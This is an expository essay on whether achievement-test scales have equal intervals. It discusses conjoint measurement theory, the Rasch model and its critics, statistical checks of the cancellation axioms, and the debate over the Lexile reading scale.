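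The table that passes also does not determine the distances between students. Suppose the questions have difficulties 0, 1 and 2. We can give Dina, Eli and Faye abilities of 0, 1.1 and 3.0, or of 0, 1.9 and 3.0, and in both cases ability minus difficulty puts all nine cells in the observed order. Eli is much closer to Dina in the first set and to Faye in the second. To decide between the two sets, we need exact matches between pairs, not just inequalities.

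### A step in difficulty as a ruler

Suppose we have found four pupils with these chances of success:

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Hugo | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Iris | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Jon | 80% | 90% | 96% |

Hugo has the same chance of answering the hard question correctly as Gita has on the medium one. The same is true of Iris compared with Hugo, and of Jon compared with Iris. Each of these three leads in ability therefore offsets the same difference in difficulty, the one between the medium and hard questions. In this sense the leads are equal, and we can give Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jon abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

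A fixed difference in difficulty between two questions serves as the unit, as a copied rod does for length. We find a series of pupils in which each differs in ability from the next by an amount that matches this unit. These pupils form a standard sequence, which we can build without joining pupils the way we lay rods end to end.

Any other step in difficulty must lead to the same conclusion. The step from easy to medium does, because Hugo has a 60% chance on the medium question and Gita has a 60% chance on the easy one, and the chances of the other neighbouring pupils match in the same way. But if Hugo's chance on the easy question were 85% instead of 80%, Iris's 80% chance on the medium question would no longer match it. Iris's lead over Hugo would then equal Hugo's lead over Gita when measured by the medium-to-hard step, but would be smaller when measured by the easy-to-medium step. This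 would violate the version of double cancellation that deals with exact ties, which Luce and Suppes call the Thomsen condition.

We don't need to assume a logistic curve. If we squared every percentage in the table, the same cells would match and the pupils would get the same abilities. We can also recover the response function afterwards. When ability minus difficulty is −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the chances of a correct answer are 20%, 35%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 96%. The trade-offs across questions show that the gap between Iris and Jon equals the gap between Gita and Hugo, but a researcher who assumed a logistic curve and looked only at the medium question would estimate the first gap to be about a fifth smaller than the second.

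Measurement requires evidence that the steps on a scale are equal. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can detect. He treated all these differences as the same size. Luce and Suppes do not accept this as representational measurement, because Fechner gave no evidence that his steps formed a standard sequence. A test maker who calls logits equal without checking the trade-offs also lacks evidence that the steps are equal.

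Nearly all eighth graders will correctly answer two easy third-grade questions, so a vertical scale can't use those questions to measure differences among eighth graders. The same unit has to be matched to harder questions for higher grades. For example, if the step in difficulty between two fourth-grade questions matches the gap between two fifth graders, and the step between two sixth-grade questions matches that same gap, the two steps are equal. The sixth-grade pair can then be used as the unit in higher grades. Comparing growth in third grade with growth in seventh grade takes a chain of such matches, and errors can build up along it.

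### The remaining conditions and the theorem

To use the ruler everywhere, we need pupils at the right levels. Solvability requires that for any pupil a and any two questions q and r, there is some pupil b whose chance of answering r correctly equals a's chance on q. The same must hold with pupils and questions swapped. This is an idealisation, because no school has a pupil at every possible level. The example of Dina, Eli and Faye lacked these exact matches, and without them the order of the cells only limits the distances to a range.

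The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large gaps between pupils. If we start from any pupil and keep taking equal steps upward, we must pass every other pupil within a finite number of steps. No finite set of answers can test this condition directly. Luce and Suppes note that measuring length requires a similar assumption.

Together with an ordering that is consistent and covers every pair, these conditions are enough. The proof is in *Foundations of Measurement*, which David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published in 1971. The first part of the theorem is that we can assign numbers φ to pupils and ψ to questions such that:

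(a, p) ≽ (b, q) exactly when φ(a) + ψ(p) ≥ φ(b) + ψ(q)

The second part is about uniqueness. Any other numbers φ* and ψ* that satisfy the same rule must have the form:

φ* = rφ + s

ψ* = rψ + t

Here r is positive and the same in both lines, while s and t can be any numbers. These are affine transformations, so ability and difficulty (−ψ) both have interval scales, with the same unit.

No other respacing works because a fixed step in difficulty acts as a ruler. If the same step offsets both the gap between Gita and Hugo and the gap between Hugo and Iris, any additive scale must give the two gaps the same length. Once we have chosen numbers for Gita and Hugo, the numbers for Iris and Jon follow. With smaller and smaller steps, we can fix every pupil's position as closely as we like.

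Luce and Suppes exclude ability and achievement testing from their survey of representational measurement. They describe such testing as counting correct answers and adjusting the counts to fit a normal distribution, without any axioms. That description is more accurate for older scoring methods than for IRT. Ballou applies the conjoint theorem to pupils and questions, which is valid whenever the theorem's conditions hold. Whether the Rasch model satisfies those conditions is a separate question from whether real answers do.

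### What a stretched scale loses

Ballou uses the theorem to answer the argument that a respaced scale fits the data equally well. If we replace the abilities of Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jon with their exponentials, as on the ξ scale, the fit stays the same. But the gaps between neighbours become 1.7, 4.7 and 12.7, even though the same step in difficulty makes up for each of them. Ballou concludes that the stretched scale loses information because it no longer shows equal trade-offs as equal differences, a property that only affine transformations preserve.

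I think he is right about the differences, but "loses information" goes too far. The stretched numbers still show the trade-offs as equal ratios, since each pupil scores about 2.7 times as high as the one before.

Luce and Narens (1983) treat multiplication and addition as representing the same conjoint structure equally well, and note that physicists conventionally multiply. Suppes and Zinnes define scale types by comparing only representations that use the same numerical relations, which allows for this choice. Ability therefore has an interval scale once we decide to represent trade-offs by subtraction.

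Measuring length depends on the same kind of decision. If we gave rods of 1, 2 and 3 metres the numbers 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, laying rods end to end would correspond to multiplying their numbers, because 2.7 times 7.4 is about 20.1. Nobody concludes from this that length is merely ordinal. The philosophers Bennett and Miller go further and argue that even the number system we use for length or mass is in a sense conventional. If pupils and questions met the conjoint conditions, the mere possibility of stretching the scale would be no better an objection to equal units of achievement than to equal centimetres.

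One researcher may use θ and report steady growth while another uses the exponential scale ξ and reports accelerating growth. If the theorem's conditions hold, both must accept that the same step in difficulty offsets each year's gain. They disagree only about whether to call those gains equal.

### Workers, machines and litres of water

Ballou's example of the workers and machines shows why that disagreement can still matter. If π_w is the share of time a worker pays attention and π_m the share of time a machine runs, the logarithm of their output is a sum:

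ln(output) = ln(π_w) + ln(π_m)

The outputs therefore have a conjoint structure, and the measurement theorist can use differences between machines to measure differences between workers. Suppose one worker's attention rises from 40% to 50% of the day, and another's rises from 80% to 100%. Moving either worker from a machine that always runs to one that runs 80% of the time would exactly cancel the improvement, so the theorist counts the two improvements as equal. The engineer with the stopwatch counts 10 percentage points for the first worker and 20 for the second.

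The theorist could not have found the engineer's scale from the order of the outputs. Taking the square root of every worker's and every machine's share leaves the outputs in the same order, but it can reverse a comparison of gains. A rise in attention from 40% to 50% is smaller than a rise from 80% to 92%, but after taking square roots, the first gain is larger (0.075 versus 0.065). The stopwatch can determine the scale because it measures how the workers spend their time, which the outputs do not record.

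Volume is a real example of the same kind. Luce and Suppes use the fact that mass is volume multiplied by density. Someone who could only compare the masses of different volumes of different substances could construct a conjoint scale of volume. Going from 2 litres of water to 4 takes twice as much water as going from 1 to 2, but the additive version of the scale would make the two steps equal, because switching to a substance half as dense would offset the increase in mass from either one.

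Physicists can connect the two kinds of evidence. If one volume of oil balances one volume of water, and a second volume of oil balances a second volume of water, then the combined oil balances the combined water. Luce and Suppes explain that because of this law, the multiplicative conjoint scale must be ordinary volume raised to some power, and physicists can choose the power so that the scales agree. Achievement tests provide trade-offs between pupils and questions, which resemble the balancing, but no way to combine amounts of learning as we combine volumes. Even if the trade-offs were perfectly regular, we could not tell from them whether θ or its exponential is closer to an amount of learning.

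Luce and Suppes describe a similar situation in the theory of decision-making. One scale of how much people value things comes from their choices between gambles, and another from how they value receiving two things together. In the theory they describe, one can be a logarithmic function of the other, and both are ratio scales. They say the right scale to use depends on the question.

### Is there one correct scale?

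Even for length, theorists have disputed whether the evidence settles which intervals are equal. Brian Ellis suggested that we could join rods at right angles instead of end to end, and measure the straight line between their free ends. Rods of 3 and 4 metres would then combine to make 5 metres, and the squares of the lengths would add (9 + 16 = 25) instead of the lengths themselves. Krantz and his co-authors agreed that this was a possible alternative. Bozin (1998) rejects it in *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement*, arguing that a given theory of length allows only one way of combining rods. On either view, the spacing of the scale depends on which operation we mean by adding lengths.

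Similarly, people mean several things by "amount learned". A scale based on trade-offs with difficulty would correctly measure those trade-offs, apart from the choice of zero and unit, but not necessarily the amount of teaching a child needs. Suppose the gap between Gita and Hugo equals the gap between Hugo and Iris on the trade-off scale, but it takes 40 hours of lessons to bring Gita to Hugo's level and 80 to bring Hugo to Iris's. A school planning its timetable has good reason to prefer the measure in hours.

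Ballou mentions another possible measure, the monetary value of higher achievement, which economists have estimated roughly when studying smaller classes. He leaves open whether anyone could estimate that value rigorously enough to obtain an interval scale. Hours of lessons are a similarly difficult measure, because they depend on the teacher and the method as well as on what the child learns.

But a rival scale does need evidence of this kind. Lord chose his cubic scale because it removed the correlation between difficulty and discrimination in his questions. That correlation depends partly on which questions the test makers wrote, so another set might require spacing the same pupils differently. Lord did not identify anything about the pupils, such as hours of lessons or trade-offs with difficulty, that equal steps on his scale would represent. So his scale gives us no reason to measure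 growth in his units instead.

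## Does fitting a Rasch model make the units equal?

The Rasch model has the additive form that conjoint measurement requires. It sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to ability minus difficulty, so one extra unit of ability offsets one extra unit of difficulty anywhere on the scale. If every pupil's chances followed the formula, and there were pupils and questions at every level, ability would have an interval scale. Some researchers go further and take the model's good fit to their data as proof of equal intervals.

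### The case for equal units

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, present the model as a practical version of conjoint theory. The theory asks whether some increasing transformation M can turn a table of probabilities into simple sums:

M(p) = a + b

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the pupil's ability and b is the question's easiness. The theory does not specify M. In the Rasch model, M is the natural logarithm of the odds. A normal ogive model in which all questions discriminate equally also has this form, with a different M.

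The Rasch model also allows for chance. Real answers are erratic, and the algebraic theory has no rule for how many violations of double cancellation to accept. Because the Rasch model predicts probabilities, a researcher can calculate how much irregularity to expect from chance alone.

Georg Rasch arrived at this kind of model while working on what was in effect a vertical scaling problem. In 1951 a Danish ministry wanted to know how 125 young people with serious reading difficulties had progressed at school. They had read harder texts as they got older, so their error counts from different ages were not comparable. *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977) recalls how he gave two or three of the texts to each of about 500 pupils and found that their errors on one text were roughly proportional to their errors on another. He modelled the expected number of errors as the pupil's weakness multiplied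 by the text's difficulty. The economist Ragnar Frisch, who saw the mathematics in 1959, was struck that the number for the person cancelled out.

The same thing happens with right and wrong answers. Take two questions with difficulties 0 and 1, and consider only pupils who answer exactly one of them correctly. The odds that it was the easier one are:

exp(θ − 0) / exp(θ − 1) = exp(1) ≈ 2.72

Ability θ cancels out, so about 73% of these pupils should have answered the easier question correctly, whether they are in third or sixth grade. Two pupils can likewise be compared without knowing how hard the questions were. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It does not determine whether to express the comparison as a difference or a ratio.

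Benjamin Wright, the model's leading American advocate, considered the cancellation a requirement. In *Fundamental Measurement for Psychology* (Wright, 1999), he argues that a model can produce useful measurement only if we can estimate its parameters independently of one another. The Rasch model meets this condition because a pupil's number of correct answers contains all the information the model uses about ability. Its response curves also never cross, so the questions have the same order of difficulty for every pupil. But a shared order of difficulty is not enough for equal intervals, since the table that failed double cancellation also had the same order for Faye, Eli and Dina.

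Perline and colleagues tested the connection on data from 490 people released from American prisons. The nine "questions" were facts such as whether the person had held a job or had ever had parole revoked. They grouped people by total score and tabulated the share of each group with a favourable answer to each question. One program searched for an increasing transformation, of any shape, that would make this table as additive as possible, and another fitted the Rasch model. The two sets of scores for people correlated at 0.997, so assuming a logistic curve made little difference to the spacing.

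This is encouraging, but the two methods were not independent. Both used a table that grouped people by total score, and as Perline and colleagues acknowledge, only the Rasch model justifies treating people with the same total as equally able. The overall fit also looked good, but six of the nine questions changed in difficulty from one score group to another, which violates the model's assumptions.

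### Nobody observes the probabilities

Representational measurement requires mapping real objects or events to numbers. Andrew Kyngdon argued in 2008 that the Rasch model does not do this, because it starts from probabilities, which nobody observes. Conjoint theory, by contrast, starts from an observable ordering, such as which pairing of worker and machine produced more.

Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten replied in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They agreed that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint scale, but argued that it could in principle. They thought the answer depends on what counts as an empirical relation, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

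Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept that expected values can't be observed. They see working with such values as ordinary science, in which a researcher assumes that an ability exists, uses that assumption to predict pupils' answers, and checks the predictions. Physicists similarly infer an atom's chance of decaying from the behaviour of many atoms. But physicists have independent reasons to treat atoms of the same isotope as alike, whereas a psychometrician needs the model to decide which pupils are alike.

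Kyngdon's objection is strong against the claim that a fitted Rasch scale is already a conjoint scale, but it doesn't rule out using pupils' answers as evidence about spacing. Among pupils who got exactly one of two questions right, we can find the share who got the easier one right. If that share changes from grade to grade, the Rasch model is wrong.

### The Rasch paradox

In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), the psychologist Joel Michell raises a different objection, about the role of error. He describes a pupil's performance on a question as ability plus a random error. The pupil succeeds when the sum exceeds the question's difficulty. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, this produces the Rasch model.

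Suppose two questions have difficulties 0 and 1, and two pupils have abilities 0.1 and 0.9. Under the Rasch model, their chances of answering the easier question correctly are 52% and 71%, and we can use this difference to work out how far apart their abilities are. Without random error, both pupils would always answer the easier question correctly and always miss the harder one. Adding questions of intermediate difficulty could show who is ahead, but not by how much. Such error-free answers form an ordinal scale called a Guttman scale, on which anyone who can answer a hard question can also answer every easier one.

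We expect a more precise instrument to tell us more, but removing all error from a Rasch scale would leave only the order. This is the Rasch paradox. Michell concludes that psychometricians derive their measurements from the shape of the error, which is what they know least about.

Klaas Sijtsma denied in 2012 that there was a paradox, and Stephen Humphry replied that it could arise if a test were precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, answered that the debate confuses formal models, ideas about how people respond to questions, and real data, and that the paradox disappears once these are kept apart. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintained that the paradox is genuine.

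Error can carry information about distance. An unsteady balance might tip towards the heavier of two parcels 70% of the time when they differ by one gram. If the balance is equally unsteady at every weight, any other pair that gives 70% also differs by one gram. We don't need to know the shape of the error distribution to conclude this.

The same is true of a test. If the random error has the same distribution for every pupil and question, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, and the cancellation conditions hold whatever the shape of the error. Michell allows for this when he says that if the shape is unknown, we can infer only order unless the cancellation conditions hold. So the paradox is a good objection to relying on an assumed logistic curve, but not to inferring equal intervals from the cancellation conditions.

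A logit is a distance relative to error. The errors in the Rasch model have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits, so one logit is a little over half of that. If pupils' answers became more erratic and every question's discrimination fell from 1 to 0.5, the Rasch model would still fit perfectly, but a gain that used to be 1 logit would now be 0.5. If older pupils answered more erratically than younger ones, their growth would look smaller for this reason alone. Test makers could detect this from the questions that two grades share, because the difficulties of those questions would be closer together when estimated from the older pupils' answers.

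The psychologist Norman Cliff worried about too much error rather than too little. In a 1993 passage that appears in *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, he wrote that the evidence for interval scales from models such as Rasch's was not compelling "because of the amount of error involved". Both worries can be right, since comparing distances requires some error, but a lot of it makes the comparisons hard to check.

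### A good fit can be uninformative

Ballou cites researchers in Chicago who rescaled a standard achievement test with the Rasch model. They said that this produced, in theory, a linear scale, and that they could then directly compare the gains of pupils who started at different levels. Ballou objects that applying a model does not give the data the structure that the model assumes. Rasch had similarly warned in 1961 that replacing observations with numerical parameters did not guarantee an interval scale, or even an order.

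Gerhard Fischer proved that if all questions have the same discrimination and its value is not fixed, only affine transformations of ability and difficulty preserve the Rasch formula. But *Measurement and Mind* (2024) points out that the proof is about the numbers in the model and cannot establish whether the same relations hold among pupils.

*Measurement and Mind* also includes a simulation. It starts with perfect Guttman answers from 1,000 people to ten questions and replaces a growing share of them with random answers. A standard statistical test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the answers were random, but indicated a good fit when about 65% or more were random. The reliability of the ten-question test fell as the share of random answers grew.

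It is no surprise that the Rasch model fits completely random answers, because if everyone has a 50% chance on every question, the model is true, with all abilities and difficulties equal. The fit at 65% random answers is more troubling. If the random answers are coin tosses, a person has a 67.5% chance on any question below their level and a 32.5% chance on any question above it, no matter how far below or above. These chances therefore contain no information about distance. The Rasch model fitted anyway, because the noise hid the difference between this sudden jump in the chance of success and the smooth curve the model assumes.

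Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that psychometricians test their models against data and often reject them, rather than simply assuming they are true. These tests cover several assumptions at once, including that a single ability underlies the answers and that the curve has the right shape, but scientists in every field test hypotheses in combination.

Michell answers that when a model fails, psychometricians never consider that the ability might be merely ordinal. In the six textbooks he examined, he found misfit attributed to other causes, such as more than one ability or unequal discriminations. Test makers also remove questions that do not fit, which makes a good fit easier to get. Michell thinks a serious test must check predictions that would fail if the ability were merely ordinal, such as those supplied by the cancellation conditions.

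Michell has the stronger argument about equal intervals. Fit tests often reject models, so they have some power, but the simulation shows that they can miss the departures from additivity that are in dispute. A good fit is useful evidence about the units only when the test would probably have detected such departures.

### When questions discriminate differently

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also question whether ability needs an additive structure. An exceptionally able pupil might miss an easy question by looking for a more complicated answer than the test maker intended. The question could still be informative about ability, even though its place in the order of difficulty differed between pupils. They add that if discriminations can take any value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all exactly equal.

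The two-parameter model allows discriminations to differ, so its curves can cross. Wright therefore held that only the Rasch model gives an interval scale of ability. The theorem that Ballou cites against this view comes from Krantz and his co-authors, who call the structure polynomial conjoint. In this structure, pupil a's chance on question p is at least as high as pupil b's chance on question q exactly when:

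α(p) × [θ(a) − δ(p)] ≥ α(q) × [θ(b) − δ(q)]

The proof groups the questions by discrimination. Within each group the curves do not cross, so a step in difficulty can be used to measure differences in ability, as in ordinary conjoint measurement. The measurements from different groups must also agree. If the questions with a discrimination of 1 imply that Hugo is halfway between Gita and Iris, so must the questions with a discrimination of 2. When this and the theorem's other conditions hold, ability and difficulty have interval scales, and discrimination has a scale on which only the unit is arbitrary.

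Units can be equal even when the curves cross. One unit of ability still multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor wherever the pupil starts, but the factor depends on the question. It is 2.72 for a discrimination of 1, 7.39 for a discrimination of 2, and 1.65 for a discrimination of 0.5. There is more to check, though, because each group needs enough questions to test its scale.

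Guessing can also make a question with a higher difficulty value easier for a weaker pupil. Take an open question of difficulty 0 that nobody can guess, and a multiple-choice question of difficulty 1 that anyone has a 25% chance of guessing. Both have a discrimination of 1. A pupil with an ability of −2 has a 12% chance of answering the open question correctly and a 29% chance on the multiple-choice question. For a pupil with an ability of 2, the chances are 88% and 80%.

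If every question were equally easy to guess, guessing would not change the order of the chances of a correct answer, so the additive structure would remain. When guessing varies, Ballou suggests treating it like discrimination and building the scale from questions that have the same discrimination and are equally easy to guess, but he had not seen anyone work out the theory for this case. He also warns that data that appear additive may not be once we take guessing into account.

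Even equal guessing distorts the scale if a test maker ignores it. On a question of difficulty 0 that pupils have a 25% chance of guessing correctly, an increase in ability from −2 to −1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.60, while an increase from 1 to 2 multiplies them by 2.57. Someone who applied the Rasch formula to that question would record gains of 0.47 and 0.95 logits for these two equal increases in ability, so the weaker pupil's progress would look half as large as the stronger pupil's.

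### What one logit means

The table shows what happens when a pupil's ability rises from 0 to 1 in the Rasch model:

| Question | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −3) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Medium (difficulty 0) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 | 0.050 | 0.135 |

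The odds grow by a factor of 2.72 in every row. On 1,000 easy questions, the pupil's mistakes would fall from about 47 to 18. On 1,000 hard questions, correct answers would rise from about 47 to 119.

Wright points out that a rise from 88% to 98% correct is about five times as large in logits as a rise from 45% to 55%. Many teachers would consider the first rise the greater achievement, because the pupil has eliminated five out of every six mistakes, so they might well find logits more sensible than percentage points.

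In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, Linacre and Fisher describe additivity as the property that one more unit adds the same amount however much there already is, and they conclude that Rasch measures have the practical status of physical measures. But what each extra logit adds equally is log-odds, and the size of a logit depends on how erratic the answers are, whereas a centimetre stays the same length when the measurer's hand becomes less steady.

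Suppose third graders gained 1 logit in mathematics last year and seventh graders gained 0.3. If the model holds, the odds of answering any given question correctly rose by a factor of 2.72 for the third graders and 1.35 for the seventh graders. A teacher could accept those figures and still deny that the seventh graders learned less, because log-odds do not measure hours of teaching or what a new skill makes possible.

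## Do real achievement tests meet the conditions?

A gain in logits has its intended meaning only if real pupils' answers follow the Rasch model closely. Psychologists have seldom checked whether their data meet the conditions for equal intervals, and Joel Michell has complained about this since 1997. He separates finding out whether an attribute is quantitative from building an instrument to measure it. An attribute is quantitative if the distances between its levels have definite sizes that we can compare and add.

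In mathematics, a pupil who can multiply is ahead of one who can only add, and a pupil who can also solve equations is further ahead, but there may be no fact about which of the two gaps is larger. Michell wants psychologists to test whether differences like these have definite sizes before they build a scale. *Attempting Measurement of Psychological Attributes* (2013) takes the same position and says that a quantitative attribute implies a structure in the data, described by conjoint theory, that researchers can look for.

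Briggs applied this demand to vertical scales in *Measuring Growth With Vertical Scales*, which contrasts a metaphorical and a classical perspective on educational measurement. People who take the metaphorical perspective talk about measuring achievement by analogy with measuring length, as NWEA does when it compares its scale to a ruler. Briggs says that most of the field takes this perspective and that it currently offers no objective method for validating a vertical scale's properties. On the classical perspective, achievement either is or isn't a quantity, and the cancellation axioms offer a way to test which.

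### Shares of pupils instead of chances

Because nobody observes a pupil's chances directly, researchers group pupils who got the same number of questions right and use the share of each group that answered a question correctly. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, give an invented example from a test of 20 questions:

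| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with 6 correct | 22% | 61% | 70% |
| Pupils with 9 correct | 36% | 72% | 76% |
| Pupils with 14 correct | 45% | 69% | 81% |

The pupils with 14 correct answers did worse on the medium question than the pupils with 9. If these were the groups' true chances, the table would violate independence, because the stronger group should do better on every question. (Student and Read also count the table as a failure of double cancellation. But that condition compares the weakest group's 70% on the easy question with the strongest group's 45% on the hard one, and it holds.)

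The shares are only estimates. With 100 pupils in each group, chance typically shifts the difference between two shares by about 6 percentage points, so a reversal of 3 points is weak evidence against the axioms. With 10,000 pupils in each group, the typical error is about 0.6 points, and the same reversal would be strong evidence.

A test of 20 questions also contains more than a million three-by-three tables, even after we leave out pupils with no correct answers or a perfect score. Some of these tables will appear to violate the axioms by chance, even if the pupils' true probabilities of answering correctly satisfy every axiom. Perline and colleagues made no allowance for this when they looked for violations in their parole data.

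### Checking the axioms statistically

George Karabatsos published a method in 2001 that does allow for sampling error, and Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, tested an improved version. His free software works roughly as follows:

1. Group the pupils by number of correct answers, leaving out any score that fewer than ten pupils obtained.
2. Pick three scores and three questions at random.
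3. Generate many sets of nine chances that satisfy the cancellation axioms, favouring sets that would make the pupils' actual answers likely.
4. For each of the nine cells, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the generated chances.
5. Count a violation wherever the observed share lies outside that range.
6. Repeat with other scores and questions, and average the violations, giving more weight to scores that more pupils obtained.

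In the example above, the stronger group's generated chance on the medium question would have to be at least as high as the weaker group's, so both would cluster around 70% or 71%. With 100 pupils in each group, the ranges would easily include the observed 72% and 69%. With 10,000 in each group, the ranges would exclude those figures, and the software would count violations.

Domingue simulated 15,000 people answering 45 questions. Such a test contains about 188 million three-by-three tables, so he drew 5,000 at random. He also tried only neighbouring scores and questions, but found that random tables were a stricter check. He reports in his 2012 dissertation, which has the same title as the article, that the method could distinguish data that satisfied the axioms from data that did not.

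He then applied it to a reading assessment designed to support equal intervals. According to Student and Read, the violation rate was more than twice that in similar data generated from the Rasch model. With a sample that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The dissertation also describes an existing test scale that seemed to satisfy the axioms under Karabatsos's method but failed under the improved one, so whether a scale appears to satisfy the axioms can depend on the statistical method.

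The reading result is strong evidence against a simple additive scale for those questions and pupils, but weaker evidence that reading ability is merely ordinal. The simplest way for data to fail the check is for some questions to discriminate more sharply than others. Ability can still have equal intervals in that case if the more complicated polynomial conditions hold. Domingue's software does not test those conditions.

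Failing the conditions may also do little practical harm. When Domingue fitted the Rasch model to some data that violated its assumptions, the estimates placed weaker pupils too close together. But the distortions had small effects in two simulations of using test scores to compare schools and to evaluate teaching programmes.

### What counts as too many violations?

The software reports a violation rate, such as 8% of comparisons, but not whether that rate is acceptable. The manual, Domingue (2024), *ConjointChecks*, gives rates of about 9% for the parole data that Perline and colleagues analysed and about 4% for test answers that Rasch published in 1960. Sample size may partly explain the difference, because the parole data came from 490 people and Rasch's from about 1,000, and a smaller sample produces more violations even when the axioms are true. The two rates therefore don't establish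 that Rasch's test satisfied the axioms and the parole questionnaire violated them.

Student and Read measured this effect. They simulated 100 sets of answers for each of 24 combinations of sample size, test length, spread of difficulty and spread of discrimination. These are the average violation rates for tests with a wide range of difficulties:

| Pupils | Questions | All questions discriminate equally | Discriminations from 0.5 to 1.7 |
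|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 250 | 50 | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Every set in the third column came from the Rasch model and so had an interval scale by construction, yet the average rate ranged from 3.2% to 15.2%. At least one researcher had treated any rate above 5% as a failure, because the software uses 95% ranges. Student and Read reject that cut-off because most of the 50-question tests in the third column would fail it, though nothing was wrong with them.

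They propose tailoring the comparison to each data set. A researcher fits the Rasch model to the real answers, uses the estimated abilities and difficulties to simulate 100 new sets of answers, and runs the check on all of them. If the real data have a higher violation rate than 95 of the 100 simulated sets, the researcher rejects equal intervals.

This makes equal intervals the default assumption, and a small study has little chance of overturning it. With 250 pupils and 50 questions, the data with unequal discriminations had slightly fewer violations than the Rasch data. A single cut-off could be set to wrongly reject 5% of Rasch data sets. If violation rates followed bell curves, the published averages and spreads suggest that, for the 50-question tests in the table, this cut-off would catch the data with unequal discriminations about 70% of the time with 1,000 pupils and less than 1%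 of the time with 250. Student and Read's tailored comparison should do better than a single cut-off. They report that it works quite consistently with 1,000 pupils but consider it too weak with 250.

Mild violations are hard to detect even with 1,000 pupils. When discriminations ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, the average violation rate was almost the same as for Rasch data, and the same rough calculation gives a detection rate of about 15%. A pass with 1,000 pupils is therefore decent evidence against large differences in discrimination but almost none against small ones.

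Domingue's check also stops at double cancellation. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, introduced a single test of the whole hierarchy of cancellation axioms, including those that involve larger tables. Passing this test would be stronger evidence that the conditions hold than passing Domingue's check.

Few people have used these methods to test whether a particular scale has equal intervals. Student and Read found that only a handful of the 67 works citing Domingue's article applied his method. One of these compared two ways of scoring a test and concluded that one produced a scale closer to an interval scale, but did not claim that either scale had equal intervals.

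### The Lexile scale

Briggs used as his example a test involving the Lexile Framework for Reading, developed by the American company MetaMetrics. The framework places readers and texts on one scale. Software calculates a text's difficulty from how common its words are and how long its sentences are, so the difficulty is known before anyone reads it. Most achievement tests have no such theory of what makes a question hard, and their makers learn its difficulty only from pupils' answers.

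Kyngdon (2010), in *Plausible measurement analogies to some psychometric models of test performance*, applied Karabatsos's method to the answers of 9,909 fourth graders. He grouped the pupils by total score and arranged the questions by their Lexile difficulty. He concluded that reading ability and question difficulty were quantitative. Trendler (2011), in *Finally the breakthrough?*, a post to a measurement mailing list, pointed out that this contradicted Michell, who had recently written that there was no evidence that abilities are quantitative.

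Kyngdon replied on the list that the answers had satisfied the axioms only after he rearranged the table, and that any judgement of the Lexile theory was premature because nobody had collected the data needed to test the axioms. He had added the example mainly to show reviewers that such a test was possible.

The rearrangement matters more for the Lexile theory than for the idea that reading ability is quantitative. An additive table stays additive when its columns are reordered, and Domingue's method also orders questions by how many pupils got them right. But a theory that predicts difficulty from words and sentences ought to get the order right. Kyngdon put the error for a single question at 170 Lexile units, and MetaMetrics says a typical fourth grader gains 8 units a month. A full test averages out much of that error, but the difficulty of any one question could be off by almost two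 years of growth.

Jack Stenner, then the head of MetaMetrics, defended the scale on different grounds. He argued that if a reader improves by 100 units and then moves to a text 100 units harder, comprehension stays the same, say at 75%. Ordinal scales, he said, do not in general support such trade-offs. He had compared the predicted difficulty of 475 articles with the difficulty readers experienced, and said the experienced difficulties had a typical error of only 12 units. But he agreed with the critics that ordinary applications of the Rasch model cannot establish that an attribute is quantitative.

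Stenner had a financial interest in the answer, but this is the right kind of evidence, because conjoint theory requires equal trade-offs. It would be much stronger if he had shown the same trade-off for weak and strong readers at every level of text. Paul Barrett, another member of the list, noted that the close agreement held for averages, while predictions for an individual could be off by as much as 100 units.

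Trendler proposed splitting the fourth graders into random groups and checking that each question had the same difficulty in all of them. This check would be too easy to pass, because random groups have a similar mix of pupils and even a flawed question would look equally hard in each. A more informative check would compare groups that differ in ability or grade. Kyngdon's pupils were all in fourth grade, so even a perfect result would not have shown that 100 units mean the same thing in third grade and in ninth.

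### Questions that never reach the test

People who build Rasch scales consider it a principle to drop questions that don't fit the model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes a new test for university students, says that misfit "demands revision of the test, not revision of the model". It adds that a test that fits the model strongly places people and questions on an interval scale.

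Test makers have good reason to drop a question that has two defensible answers or a misprint. But a fractions question may misfit because pupils who are otherwise strong have not yet studied fractions. That misfit is evidence about how children learn mathematics, and removing the question makes the subject look more regular than it is. If a test maker tries out 60 questions, drops the 20 that fit worst and finds that the other 40 satisfy the axioms, the result applies to whatever those 40 questions measure. Nobody has shown that mathematics, as the curriculum defines it, has equal intervals.

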